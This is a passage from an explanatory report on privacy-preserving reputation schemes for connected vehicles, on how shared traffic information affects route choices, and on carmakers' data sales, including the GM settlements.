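It makes sense to divide the record by what causes errors. A faulty sensor stays with the car after a sale, so the estimate of its accuracy should too. A person who invents hazards may do so in any car, so the record of manual reports and any privileges should follow the driver. Keeping the whole score on the car would add little privacy for drivers. Brecht and colleagues point out that most private cars have a single registered owner, so someone who can track the car can usually identify a person.

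### BARS, step by step

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *BARS*, propose a reputation system in which the score carries over when the pseudonym changes. It uses blockchains, which are shared ledgers that participants can add to but can't secretly alter.

1. A car gives a law enforcement authority its first public key and proof of its identity. If these are in order, that authority tells a separate certificate authority to issue a certificate.
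2. The certificate contains the public key, the car's reputation score and an expiry date, but no name.
3. To change pseudonyms, the car creates a new pair of keys. It sends the law enforcement authority both the old and the new public key, again with proof of identity.
4. The law enforcement authority approves a new certificate with the car's current score. The certificate authority sees the new key but doesn't learn which old key it replaces.
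5. The certificate authority publishes the new certificate, which goes into one ledger, while withdrawn keys go into another. A car that receives a message checks that the sender's certificate is in the first ledger and that its key isn't in the second.
6. Roadside units and vehicles record every broadcast message in a third ledger. If a driver disputes a warning, the law enforcement authority investigates and adjusts the scores.

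An honest warning raises the sender's score by a fraction of the gap between that score and the ceiling of 100. If two cars have the same score, the second to report a hazard gains only about 37 percent as much as the first. False warnings and false complaints lower the score.

Lu and colleagues simulated three vehicles over 100 hours. One reported honestly, one sent five false warnings and later five false complaints, and one refused to take part. The scores changed as designed, but the test didn't measure how easily an observer could follow the vehicles.

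A driver can't escape a bad score under BARS, because getting a new certificate requires the old key and proof of identity. The law enforcement authority can therefore identify the driver behind any pseudonym without another party's help. It could also use the ledger of messages to reconstruct that driver's trips. If its list of identities leaked, anyone with a copy of the ledger could do the same, and nobody could erase the record.

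Outsiders may also be able to link pseudonyms. If the ledgers show that a key whose certificate had a score of 83.6 has been withdrawn, and a new certificate with the same score appears at about the same time, an observer could reasonably guess that both belong to the same car. Rounding the scores and issuing certificates in large batches would make the certificates harder to link.

Another weakness is that the scores on a car's certificates could be out of date by the time it uses them. Lu and colleagues assume one new block every ten minutes when calculating how much storage the ledgers need. At that rate, a car that changes pseudonyms every five minutes would have to collect certificates in advance.

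### Ring signatures

A *ring signature* shows that one member of a group signed a message without revealing which one. To report ice, a car could combine its own keys with the public keys of nine other cars. Anyone could check that one of the ten had signed, and the other nine wouldn't have to do anything. If all ten had good scores, the roadside unit could confirm that the report came from a car with a good score.

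*Efficient and Spontaneous Privacy-Preserving Protocol for Secure Vehicular Communications* (2009) compares ring signatures with *group signatures*, in which a manager controls who belongs to the group and can reveal who signed. Nobody can reveal the signer of an ordinary ring signature, but the 2009 protocol uses a variant that lets a set of authorities do so. In *Private reputation retrieval in public* (2015), Chen, Li and colleagues use group signatures in a reputation system for road warnings.

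Complete anonymity makes it impossible to keep a reputation up to date. The authority doesn't know which of the ten scores to lower if the ice report is false, or whom to reward if it is true. *An Anonymous Communication Scheme based on Ring Signature in VANETs* (2014) reports that its scheme needs about as much computation as a normal signature, but leaves better ways of tracing malicious users to future work.

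A ring signature can still help to confirm an event. In *Privacy-Preserving Vehicular Announcements Aggregation Scheme Based on Threshold Ring Signature* (2014), a car that sees an event asks other witnesses for partial signatures. When it has enough, it combines them into a warning that shows how many different vehicles support it, but not which ones. This would stop one car from posing as 12 witnesses, but the authority couldn't tell which witnesses to pay.

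### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it, as *Hermes Seal* (2026) explains. A car could prove that the authority had given it a score of at least 80 without revealing its exact score, the certificate or any earlier pseudonym. The proof would not show whether the car's latest report was true.

The proof can include a tag that the car calculates from its secret key and the event. If the same car votes twice on one crash, the tags match and the roadside unit discards the second vote. Its tags for different crashes don't match, so nobody can use them to track the car.

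*Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) describes PUCA, a scheme whose anonymous credentials keep anyone from finding out who is behind a pseudonym. This means an authority can't look up whose score to lower after a false report. One solution would be to make credentials expire every week. To renew, a car would have to prove that it had never used any of the pseudonyms on a list of false reporters. A driver who had lied couldn't do this and would lose her standing without anyone learning her name.

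| Method | Who can identify the sender | Can the authority punish a false report? |
|---|---|---|
| BARS | The law enforcement authority alone | Yes |
| Group signature | The group's manager | Yes |
| Ordinary ring signature | Nobody | No |
| Revocable ring signature | The chosen authorities | Yes |
| Anonymous credential | Nobody | Only if the car has to renew it |

### A starting reputation for newcomers

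A minimum reputation score can leave newcomers stuck. *Onionchain* (2019) notes that a new vehicle may never get the chance to earn a reputation, because others prefer to deal with vehicles that already have one. *An Efficient and Fair Map-Data-Sharing Mechanism for Vehicular Networks* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving each new vehicle an initial score.

In their scheme, a map company announces a budget and a minimum reputation. Vehicles bid by stating how much data they can collect and their price per unit. An automated auction chooses among the vehicles that meet the minimum. A "reputation unit", run by the vehicle administration, updates the scores afterwards. A vehicle receives a growing bonus for an unbroken run of reliable contributions and a growing penalty for repeated bad data, though both level off. The penalty also takes the vehicle's history into account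 so that one mistake does limited damage.

A generous starting score is safe only if nobody can claim it twice. The vehicle administration can prevent a second claim because it registers each vehicle's real identity and issues all its pseudonyms. Like the law enforcement authority in BARS, it can also identify any driver without another party's help. The map company sees a new pseudonym each time a vehicle shares data, but the administration uploads the vehicle's score to a blockchain, and the score might help an observer link the pseudonyms.

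Fan and colleagues tested several minimum scores with 50 simulated vehicles, whose scores ranged from 0.4 to 1, and a budget of 2,000.

| Minimum score | Average spending | Average data collected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,102 |
| 0.7 | 1,993 | 998 |
| 0.8 | 1,565 | 793 |
| 0.9 | 863 | 401 |

Raising the minimum to 0.9 cut spending by more than half, but only because the company bought less data. The price per unit rose from 1.8 to 2.2. Fan and colleagues don't give the starting score, which is the number that matters most to newcomers. If it were 0.6 and the company required 0.7, newcomers would remain shut out. The experiments also didn't include newcomers as a separate group.

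Fan and colleagues report that their scheme distributed payments more equally than an auction that ignored reputation. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and approaches 1 when one participant gets everything, was 0.175 under their scheme and 0.362 under the auction. But four of the ten vehicles in this test were below the minimum score. If those four earned nothing, the coefficient for all ten would be at least 0.4, even with equal payments to the other six. The 0.175 must therefore cover only the vehicles that were allowed to take part, so it isn't evidence that the scheme is fair to those it excludes.

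### Computing time and delay

A car that sends ten messages a second has 100 milliseconds for each. *VehiclePassport* (2025) reports creating a zero-knowledge proof that a value such as battery health exceeds a threshold in about 22 milliseconds on a six-core processor, and checking it in less than 5. Proving that a score exceeds a threshold is a similar task. A car's onboard unit may be slower, but it would need a new proof only when it changed pseudonyms. If 100 nearby cars each changed pseudonyms every five minutes, a roadside unit would check an average of one proof every three seconds.

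The size of the proof could be a bigger problem than the speed of creating it. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) describes a method that works with existing digital driving licences. A modern smartphone can create a proof in less than two seconds, but the proof takes up a few hundred kilobytes, while a status message takes about 100 bytes, according to Lu and colleagues. If a proof is 300 kilobytes and the radio channel carries 6 megabits a second, the 100 cars would use about 13 percent of the channel just to send their proofs. They could send the proofs over the mobile network instead.

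More ambitious proofs are still too slow for urgent warnings. For example, a car might need to prove that its software had found a hazard in a camera image without revealing the image. *Hermes Seal* cites systems that take 20 to 53 seconds to create a proof for a neural network's output. That delay might be acceptable if the authority only needed the proof before paying for a report.

Anonymous checks that don't involve a score can be fast. *Privacy-Preserving and Simultaneous Authentication in High-Density V2X Networks* (2025) calculates a total delay of 16 to 30 milliseconds for a group of 100 vehicles, depending on the type of radio link. It leaves the effects of vehicle speed to later work. Other recent designs still rely on a trusted authority to issue pseudonym certificates. In *SALT-V* (2025), each car receives them in batches of about 1,000.

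Quantum computers may force designers to replace much of this cryptography. Brecht and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough quantum computer could break the signatures in the American system, and that its method for requesting many certificates at once would need a redesign. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) proposes a quantum-resistant way to issue pseudonyms, and *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) applies zero-knowledge methods to the messages. The 22-millisecond proof relies on elliptic curves, which are also vulnerable, so an attacker with a large enough quantum computer could forge proof of a good score.

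## When individual route choices and shared traffic information conflict

Even if every driver shares accurate data and the traffic management centre passes all of it on, traffic can be slower than necessary, because drivers use the information to shorten their own trips and ignore the delay they cause to others. They may also avoid a road whose condition nobody knows, so nobody finds out whether it is clear.

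### A fast road that everyone hears about

Two roads lead from a suburb to the city, and 1,000 drivers make the trip each morning. The motorway always takes 30 minutes. The river road takes 10 minutes when empty and another minute for every 50 cars on it. At first, only 500 drivers know about the river road. Their trip takes 20 minutes, and the average for all 1,000 drivers is 25.

Then a navigation app shows the river road to everyone. Drivers keep leaving the motorway until all 1,000 are on the river road, which now takes 30 minutes too. The newly informed drivers save no time, and the 500 who were already using the river road lose 10 minutes each.

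The even split was the best possible. With 500 cars on the river road, one more driver saves 10 minutes by joining them but delays each of the others by 1.2 seconds, a total of 10 minutes. After that, every driver who switches adds more total delay for the others than she saves.

Old data can make the crowding worse. If 1,500 drivers see that the river road takes 20 minutes and choose it before the app updates, their trip takes 40 minutes, 10 minutes longer than on the motorway.

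If drivers value their time equally, a toll worth 10 minutes would restore the even split. A navigation service could also restore it if the fast road changed from day to day and only the service knew which it was. The service would send a random half of the drivers each way. A driver told to turn left couldn't tell whether she was being sent to the 20-minute road or the 30-minute one, so she would have no reason to turn right instead, and the average would stay at 25 minutes. *Implementing the Wisdom of Waze* studies such a service on parallel roads and finds that advice drivers are willing to follow can reduce the loss from selfish routing.

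### The informational Braess paradox

On some networks, when one group of drivers learns about more roads and nobody else's knowledge changes, that group's trips take longer once everyone has adjusted their routes. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) names this effect after Braess's 1968 finding that adding a road to a network can slow traffic down.

In one of their examples, drivers can travel from a town to the city by motorway or through a village, which has two roads in and two roads out. The units here are converted to cars and minutes.

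| Road | Minutes | Who knows it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 per 1,000 cars | Everyone |
| Old road to the village | 7.5, plus 10 per 1,000 cars | 3,250 commuters |
| Shortcut to the village | 5 per 1,000 cars | 1,000 locals |
| Lake road to the city | 13.3 per 1,000 cars | 3,250 commuters |
| Hill road to the city | 20 in any traffic | 1,000 locals |

At first, 2,500 commuters use the motorway and 750 take the old road and the lake road. All the locals take the shortcut and the hill road. Every trip takes 25 minutes.

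An app then shows the shortcut to the commuters. Of these, 1,500 take it and continue on the lake road, while the other 1,750 use the motorway. The shortcut has become slower, so the locals move to the motorway. Every trip now takes 27.5 minutes, including the commuters' trips. The hill road, which never gets congested, is empty.

Acemoglu and colleagues also identify the networks on which this cannot happen, whatever the travel times. In the simplest of them, every route includes at least one stretch of road that no other route uses. Networks made by joining these end to end are also safe. The suburb's two roads each have a stretch of their own, which is why the newly informed drivers there were no worse off, though they gained nothing. The village network doesn't meet this condition, because the route along the shortcut and the lake road shares both its parts with other routes.

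For every network that fails the condition, some combination of travel times produces the paradox. Few real networks meet the condition, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that route guidance may make traffic worse. Their result shows that the paradox is possible almost anywhere, but not how often it happens. They also find that the condition is less strict if only one group lacks information and the app tells it about every road. The paradox can then occur only if two routes use the same road in opposite directions.

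Whether the paradox can occur also depends on how performance is defined. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) finds that ring-shaped networks are immune under one definition and that all networks are immune under another.

### The first driver over the pass

A storm may have blocked a mountain pass. Compared with driving over a clear pass, taking the valley road adds 10 minutes and running into a blockage adds 44. If the chance of a blockage is one in four, trying the pass adds 11 minutes on average, so a driver who thinks only of her own trip takes the valley road. The next driver knows no more than she did and does the same. The pass could be clear all week without anybody finding out. University of Warwick's *the wisdom of the crowd* (2013) describes the same tension among Waze users, who all benefit from other people's exploring but don't want to explore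 themselves.

Suppose one driver sets out each hour, conditions on the pass don't change, and a planner gives each driver's time 90 percent of the weight of the previous driver's. If drivers choose selfishly, nobody tries the pass, and the total weighted loss is 10 / (1 − 0.9), or 100 minutes. If the first driver tries it, she loses 11 minutes on average, and there is a one-in-four chance that everyone after her has to use the valley road. The total is then 11 + 0.25 × 90, or 33.5 minutes, about a third of the loss under selfish choice.

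In *Recommending Paths*, Li, Courcoubetis and Duan (2018) study a more realistic version, in which the uncertain road switches between a good and a bad state and drivers can't be certain of its state from a single trip. They prove that selfish choice can make total weighted travel time up to 1/(1 − *β*) times as long as under the best policy, where *β* is the weight on the next driver's time. This limit is 10 when *β* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The ratio gets close to the limit only in extreme cases, such as when the road is almost certainly clear and its state hardly ever changes. If drivers don't share reports at all, the ratio has no upper limit, so shared information is valuable even when everyone uses it selfishly.

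### Giving advice and hiding the reports

Li and colleagues propose that the platform hide past reports from drivers and tell each driver only which road to take. They prove that drivers will then follow the best policy, even if they know exactly how the platform works.

A driver told to take the valley road can infer that the pass looks worse for her, so she obeys. If the platform recommends the pass, she can't tell whether she is exploring or someone has just found it clear. Suppose one in 20 of these recommendations is for exploring, at an average loss of 11 minutes, and the rest follow a report that the pass is clear. By obeying, she then loses about half a minute on average, much less than the 10 minutes she would lose in the valley.

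Li and colleagues also tested a learning algorithm that bases its recommendations on the most recent reports. Using only the last three gave nearly optimal results, so the platform doesn't need a perfect model of the road.

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, work out how quickly a planner can get people to explore. The payoffs in their example can stand for minutes saved compared with a driver's usual route. The first new road saves between −1 and 5 minutes, with an average of 2, and the second saves between −5 and 5, with an average of 0. All values in each range are equally likely, and the time each road saves stays fixed.

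The first driver takes the first road. If an app publishes the result, the second driver will try the second road only if the first one saved no time, and the chance of that is one in six. The app can make this trial more likely by withholding the result and recommending the second road whenever the first saved a minute or less. The first road saves 0 minutes on average in those cases, so the second driver loses nothing by following the recommendation. The third driver will follow it even if the app gives it for savings of up to 3.23 minutes, because the second driver may already have found the second road to be better. By the fourth driver, the app can get someone to try the second road however much time the first one saved.

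| What the app tells drivers | Chance that someone tries the second road | Average saving for later drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 2.00 minutes |
| Every result | 17% | 2.25 minutes |
| Only which road to take | 100% | 2.60 minutes |

Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of drivers who have to explore stays below a fixed limit no matter how many drivers follow, so the average loss per driver shrinks towards zero as more drivers follow. If drivers don't know their place in the sequence, the planner can achieve the best possible result, because each of them could equally well be one of the many who benefit. A planner with some money to spend should use all of it to persuade the second driver. In the pass example, the first driver needs compensation for only one minute, or 20 cents if she values her time at €12 an hour.

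These results depend on drivers arriving one at a time and not slowing each other down. *Distributed Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games* (2024) shows that recommendations alone can fail when many people drive at once. If the app advises thousands of drivers together, a driver told to take the pass learns only that the app is directing at least one car there. This hardly changes her estimate of the risk, so she ignores the advice.

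According to *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games* (2024), when roads can become congested, too few selfish drivers try an uncertain road when it looks bad, and too many use it when it looks good. The paper proposes hiding reports from one group of drivers, giving recommendations to the others, and changing the size of the groups as conditions change. But *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games* (2024) proves that no scheme based on information alone can remove all the loss from selfish choices in the worst case, because drivers who have just used a road know what it is like regardless of what the app shows.

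### Paying for detours

The earlier *Dynamic routing for social information sharing* (Li, Courcoubetis and Duan, 2016) models drivers who all benefit from information about two roads, one of which costs more to use. Each driver's contribution is negligible, so everyone free rides by taking the cheaper road, and nobody collects information on the other. In the worst case, this loses half of the possible benefit.

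One remedy is to charge drivers who take the cheaper road and pay those who take the detour. Suppose the detour costs a driver €1 and the planner wants 30 percent of drivers to take it. Each driver on the cheaper road pays 30 cents, and each driver on the detour receives 70 cents. The payments balance, and every driver bears a net cost of 30 cents.

A driver who values the information at only 20 cents would rather leave the scheme. The planner can keep her by lowering the charge, but then fewer drivers will take the detour. Li and colleagues prove that if all drivers value the information equally, the payments can achieve the best possible result. If drivers value it differently, the worst case is again a loss of half the benefit.

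The other remedy is to give drivers on the cheap road only part of the information. A driver who values all of it at €3 will take the €1 detour if staying on the cheap road would mean losing more than a third of the information. This requires no payments, and nobody has a reason to leave, since even partial information is better than none. But it withholds information that could be shared for free, and in the worst case it too loses half of the possible benefit. Combining the two remedies guarantees more than 70 percent of that benefit, because restricting information a little allows a lower charge.

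### Four aims that can conflict

Both remedies satisfy individual rationality, incentive compatibility and budget balance, but neither guarantees the best result. Suppose each driver *i* knows something the planner doesn't, such as how much she values her time or dislikes tracking. The planner asks for this information and uses the answers to choose an outcome (who shares data, or who drives where) and a payment *p*ᵢ from each driver, which is negative if she receives money. The outcome is worth *v*ᵢ to her, so her payoff is *v*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ. The planner wants the three properties from Ana and Ben's icy road and a fourth, *efficiency*, which means that the outcome has the highest possible total value, *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ. Here, individual rationality and incentive compatibility apply to each driver's expected payoff when the others answer honestly, and budget balance requires the payments to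 add up to zero or more.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that even one seller and one buyer generally can't have all four. Suppose a mapping company wants a driver's camera recording. The driver values the privacy she would lose by sharing it, and the company values the recording, at somewhere between €0 and €1. All amounts in that range are equally likely, and neither side knows the other's figure. Efficiency requires a sale whenever the company's figure is higher than the driver's.

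A driver who would lose 20 cents by sharing a recording has a reason to claim 40, and the company has a reason to understate what it would pay. The planner can remove both incentives to lie by paying the driver the company's stated value and charging the company the driver's stated loss, because neither can then improve their own price by lying. But if the recording is worth 70 cents to the company, the driver receives 70 and the company pays only 20, so somebody else has to provide the other 50. Over all possible pairs of losses and values, the shortfall averages a sixth of a euro, or about 17 cents. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other rules could achieve individual rationality, incentive compatibility and efficiency with a smaller subsidy.

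Without a subsidy, the best possible rules allow a sale only if the recording is worth at least 25 cents more to the company than the driver loses by selling it. These rules block 44 percent of the worthwhile sales, but those are the least valuable ones, so the driver and the company lose only 16 percent of the total gain.

### Whether the theorem applies to road data

The theorem applies only when there is some doubt about whether the sale is worthwhile. If every driver's loss were below 10 cents and every report were worth at least 20 cents, a fixed price of 15 cents would achieve all four aims. An automatic report of wheel slip under a changing pseudonym may come close to this, but a month of location records doesn't, because some drivers object to tracking far more than others and the planner can't tell who they are.

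The theorem also assumes that the two sides' valuations are independent. But drivers' privacy concerns probably rise and fall together, for example after news of a data leak. In theory, a planner could use this correlation to check each driver's answer against the others', but the payments might have to be very large. Another assumption is that people value an extra dollar the same however much money they have. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) relax this assumption and find cases in which efficient trade is possible.

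A bigger difference is that a road scheme involves many people and produces information they all use, which can make the problem worse. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) prove that when a group can go ahead with something only if everyone agrees, the chance that it reaches an efficient agreement falls to zero as the group grows. Each member can hold out for better terms, and in a large group one person's honesty hardly affects the decision. A traffic centre would face this problem if it needed every driver's consent. But it can often measure congestion with data from a few percent of cars, so it can do without the drivers who object most.

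A public authority can also give up one of the four aims, either by paying the subsidy from tax revenue or by accepting some inefficiency. With a fixed price of 50 cents, the driver and the mapping company would still get 75 percent of the possible gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) proves that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gain, provided that the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. So although the impossibility theorem is a good reason to distrust a scheme that promises all four aims, a scheme that achieves most of them can still be worth trying.

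### A routing scheme with balanced payments

Wang, Peeta and Wang (2021), in *Incentive-based Decentralized Routing for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles using Information Propagation*, propose a scheme that meets every aim except efficiency on average. It is designed for roads on which every car drives itself and can exchange data with roadside units. At short intervals, it does the following for a group of cars with the same starting point and destination:

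1. The cars send the roadside units their current routes and how much their owners value their time.
2. The system calculates how many cars should take each route to keep total travel time in the surrounding area low.
3. It assigns the fastest routes to the cars whose owners value time most.
4. Cars on fast routes pay those on slow ones, by amounts that leave nobody preferring another car's route and payment.

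In an example with 20 cars, the fastest route takes about 290 units of time and the slow ones about 331. The ten cars that get the two faster routes each pay about 12.4 units of money, and the other ten each receive about 12.4. Taking the fastest route instead of a slow one therefore costs an owner about 24.8. That is worth paying for an owner who values each unit of time at 1.00, since the time saved is worth 41.5 to them, but not for one who values it at 0.45, since it is worth only 18.7.

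Drivers can still lose on a particular trip. If a car is already on the fastest route and stays there, its owner pays 12.4 and gains nothing. Wang and colleagues assume that the initial routes are random, so good and bad luck even out over many trips. This assumption helps the scheme avoid the impossibility result, because it compares each driver's new route with an average one instead of the one she would have taken. A commuter who has worked out the fastest route to work may not accept that comparison.

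Even on average, drivers benefit only if the new routes are faster. If the routes are slower for one group, the scheme pays that group with money from groups whose trips get faster. The budget then balances only over the long run, if total travel time falls and the groups value time equally on average.

Honesty isn't guaranteed either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a 1979 result by Green and Laffont that no scheme can combine guaranteed honesty, a balanced budget and the absence of envy. They show that if values of time are spread evenly over a range, a driver in a group of *n* cars can gain on average only by overstating hers by less than 2/*n* of that range. With 20 cars, the limit is a tenth of the range. If drivers have to choose from a list of values and the group is large enough, overstating by even one step brings no gain on average. For values from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.01, the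 group needs at least 160 cars.

They expect most groups to be large enough. But on a road carrying 2,000 cars an hour, 160 cars take almost five minutes to pass, and all of them would need to have the same destination. Real values of time aren't spread evenly either. They depend partly on income, so poorer drivers would tend to get the slower routes, although the scheme would pay them for it.

The scheme also loses some efficiency because it treats traffic outside the local area as fixed. Wang and colleagues leave testing the routing and payments together to later work. They also suggest adding a reputation system to ensure that cars take their assigned routes, since a car could accept a payment of 12.4 for the slow route and then drive the fast one. The payments encourage honesty only about the value of time, so they do nothing to prevent false traffic reports.

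### Withholding information and drivers' trust

Many of these remedies require a road authority or an app to withhold some of what it knows from drivers. Drivers may object that they supplied the reports and should be able to see them. The Waze users whom Adornes and Muniz interviewed said they shared information because they used other people's, so withholding it could reduce the sharing that the scheme depends on. Kremer and colleagues recognise a similar danger. They cite one of Waze's founders, who said that the app sometimes sends a driver down a road because it lacks information about that road, and warn that Waze must be careful how often it "sacrifices" drivers in this way.

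One reply is that the method doesn't require deception. In the model by Li and colleagues, drivers know the rule and follow it because it benefits them on average. An authority could publish its rule and let independent auditors check that it complies. This answers the charge of dishonesty, but a driver stuck behind a landslide may not care that the advice was good on average.

Defenders can also point out that only a few drivers have to explore. In the model by Kremer and colleagues, four drivers are enough to find out about both roads. But real roads change, so an authority would need new explorers after every storm, and early-morning drivers might have to explore repeatedly.

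A more practical problem is that drivers have other sources of traffic information. If one app hides its reports and another publishes them, drivers can check the first app's advice against the second app's reports. The models also assume that drivers keep using the service whatever happens to them, so they can't show how much trust an authority would lose.

For a single uncertain road, an authority can avoid the issue by openly asking drivers to test it or by sending a maintenance vehicle. For example, it could tell drivers that nobody has reported on a mountain pass since a storm and offer a small payment to the first who tries it. If the hazard may be ice, which Li and colleagues include in their model, the authority should certainly send the vehicle, because a driver who finds ice may crash.

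Crowding is harder to solve while sharing all traffic information. In the suburb, telling everyone about the river road adds 5,000 minutes to drivers' total travel time every morning. A toll would prevent this without hiding anything, but drivers might resent it more than incomplete advice. Either way, the authority can still broadcast every hazard warning and withhold at most the comparison of travel times.

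## Companies and laws that decide for the driver

Arguments about rewards and reputation apply only if drivers choose whether to share data. For many cars, the buyer or a salesperson makes that choice only once, by accepting a set of terms at the dealership. From then on, the car sends data to its manufacturer over the mobile network, and a road authority that wants the data has to ask the manufacturer.

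### From the driver to the carmaker

Northeastern University researchers Gillespie and Wilson wrote in 2024 that, as far as they knew, every recent model in the major markets had an always-on internet connection and a companion smartphone app. Much of the data a car's computers exchange never leaves the car. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, says steering and braking data usually stay on board, while services such as automatic crash notification have to send data out.

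The data that carmakers collect can be very detailed. *Analyzing Privacy Implications of Data Collection in Android Automotive OS* (2024) found that one carmaker sampled speed about 25 times a second, more than twice as often as a car broadcasts status messages. That carmaker's privacy policies covered only 13 percent of the types of vehicle data that the researchers identified. Changing a car's pseudonym can hide it from somebody listening beside the road, but not from a manufacturer that knows its identification number.

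A carmaker has different reasons for sharing data than a driver does. In the example of the broken-down van, the sender gained nothing, but if the sender's carmaker had made 100 of the 1,000 later cars, its customers would save 50 seconds in total. A carmaker that wants satisfied customers therefore has a reason to pass on the warning. But it might prefer to warn only its own customers, because better warnings help sell cars. It can also sell the data to buyers who have no interest in traffic, while its customers lose privacy.

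Fleet operators and navigation companies also decide for many people at once. A delivery company can switch on data sharing in all its vans without asking the drivers. A navigation company collects speeds from everyone who follows its directions, so a driver who objects may have to give up the app.

Written consent often covers far more than traffic management. In 2023, Mozilla Foundation's *It's Official* reported that 19 of 25 car brands said in their policies that they could sell personal data, and more than half said they could give data to the government or police on request. Chougule, Chamola and colleagues (2026), in *How Safe Is Your Data in Connected and Autonomous Cars*, add that companies often access car data without explicit permission and keep it longer than necessary.

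### What 21 cars sent

In 2026, researchers from Northeastern University and the testing organisation Consumer Reports recorded where cars send data. *Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Cars* (Walford, 2026) describes tests on 21 vehicles from model years 2022 to 2025. The researchers put one car at a time in a tent that blocked radio signals and connected it to a Wi-Fi access point that logged its outgoing traffic. They collected data from cars that were parked, moving at moderate speeds, or accelerating, braking and swerving sharply. They also tried every available function in 30 companion apps.

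James (2026) reports in *Study finds many new cars share your data with third-party companies* that 19 of the 21 vehicles contacted at least one third party. According to Walford, all but two of the 30 apps passed data to outside firms that work in advertising or analytics. Seven apps gave away details that could identify a person, such as a name, an exact location or the car's vehicle identification number. Several apps sent the identification number together with an email address or a location, which could let an advertiser match the car to an existing profile of its owner.

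The Mercedes-Benz EQS, the Range Rover and the Buick Envista produced no advertising or tracking traffic, although they contacted other outside domains. A connected car can evidently work without contacting advertisers, so carmakers whose cars do contact them are choosing to allow it.

The researchers accepted all the terms, as a driver who wanted every feature would. Their results show what happens after someone agrees to everything, but not how much a driver could prevent by refusing. Encryption hid the contents of many transmissions, so the study is better evidence of who receives data than of what they receive. The cars were also not a representative sample, as many were electric to avoid the danger of running a combustion engine in a closed tent.

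### The General Motors settlements

General Motors (GM) agreed to two settlements in 2026 over the sale of driving data, worth $232.75 million in total. It settled with California for $12.75 million in May. In October, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced a $220 million settlement between GM and a coalition of 36 attorneys general (*Attorney General Ellison wins $7.1M from General Motors*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission had finalised a separate order against GM in January, according to CyberInsider's *California hits GM with record $12.75M fine for selling driver location data*.

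The fullest official account is *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office. It alleges that between 2020 and 2024 GM sold drivers' names, contact details, locations and driving behaviour to two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis. The data came from OnStar, a service that gives directions and can call an ambulance after a crash. The brokers wanted to build a driver rating for insurers. Meanwhile, GM's privacy policy stated that the company did not sell driving or location data.

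Many drivers had not knowingly agreed even to the collection of their data. *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data* (Walford, 2026) reports the states' allegation that a single sign-up enrolled customers in both OnStar and Smart Driver, a feature GM promoted as a way to drive more safely. Michigan's attorney general said dealership employees often accepted the terms for customers without their knowledge. The states also alleged that the OnStar app told more than 370,000 enrolled drivers that they were not enrolled. GM settled without a court ruling on the claims and said it had ended Smart Driver in 2024.

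GM earned only about $2 per driver from the sales. California puts the company's nationwide revenue from the two brokers at about $20 million, and Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that the states count nearly 10.3 million affected drivers. De Jong's Dutch respondents wanted about €124 a month to accept sharing with unnamed third parties. Even if their figure is ten times too high, one month's compensation would have cost GM more than it earned from the average driver over the whole period, so the sales were profitable only because GM didn't have to compensate drivers.

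The settlements cost GM almost 12 times what it earned from the brokers. If another carmaker saw a one-in-ten chance of a similar penalty, its expected loss would be about $23 million, more than the $20 million GM earned. But the penalty came years after the first sales, and the chance of detection may have looked much smaller when those sales began.

Under the California settlement, which is subject to court approval, GM can't sell driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. Within 180 days, it must also delete the driving data it holds unless customers expressly agree otherwise, with limited exceptions for internal use. Under the multistate settlement, GM needs drivers' clear permission before it collects or shares their driving and location data, as Nguyen (2026) explains in *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM*. Independent auditors will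 check that dealerships no longer enrol customers without their consent.

California's investigators found that the sales had not directly affected drivers there, probably because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. That limit on use protected drivers who didn't know anyone was collecting their data. A road authority could likewise reduce drivers' privacy concerns by accepting a legal ban on passing its data to insurers. The settlements don't show whether drivers now trust public schemes less.

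### When companies share with a city

In the model by Wang and colleagues, a city that wants data from mobility companies first sets a minimum accuracy for each company's data. This limits how much noise a company can add to protect its privacy. A minimum that is too strict can stop companies from sharing at all.

For example, a ride-hailing company that sent rough data might gain €50 a day from better-timed signals at a privacy cost of €20, for a net gain of €30. If it sent precise data, it might gain €60 at a privacy cost of €70, for a net loss of €10. The company would therefore share rough data, but if the city insisted on precise data, it would send nothing.

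Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of a road in Hangzhou with three junctions. Two companies, each operating 20 percent of the vehicles, could report where and when their vehicles joined queues at red lights, and the city would use the reports to reset its signals. Neither company shared when the city demanded very accurate data, but both did when it accepted more noise, and the signals then worked better than they would have with no data. The researchers chose how much weight each company gave to privacy, so the simulation doesn't show how much noise a real city would have to accept.

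The noise provides *differential privacy*, which means that the shared results look almost the same whether or not any particular trip is in the data. A number called the privacy budget limits the difference, and a smaller budget requires more noise. Hiding business secrets takes much more noise than hiding a single customer's trip. If the budget for one trip is 0.5, the same noise gives a change of ten vehicles in the fleet a budget of 5, which is a guarantee ten times weaker.

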